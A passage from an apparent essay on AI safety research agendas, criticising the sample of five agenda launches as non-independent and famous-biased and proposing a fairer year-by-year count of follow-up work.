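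The cases are not independent either. Christiano helped write the 2016 paper and founded the organisation behind ELK. Evans and his colleague Martín Soto co-wrote both the emergent misalignment paper and the joint paper on readable reasoning. All five launches are also well known, including the disappointing ones. The comparison leaves out agendas by unknown people that nobody noticed and agendas by famous people that have been forgotten. Counting the former would make status look more important, while counting the latter would make it look less important.

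A fairer sample would include every agenda that appeared in a given year and count the follow-up work on each after the same length of time. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which would help find the forgotten ones. The most informative cases would be agendas from famous researchers who offered no experiment and from unknown researchers who offered a cheap one, because most agendas launched by well-funded teams have both fame and a cheap experiment.
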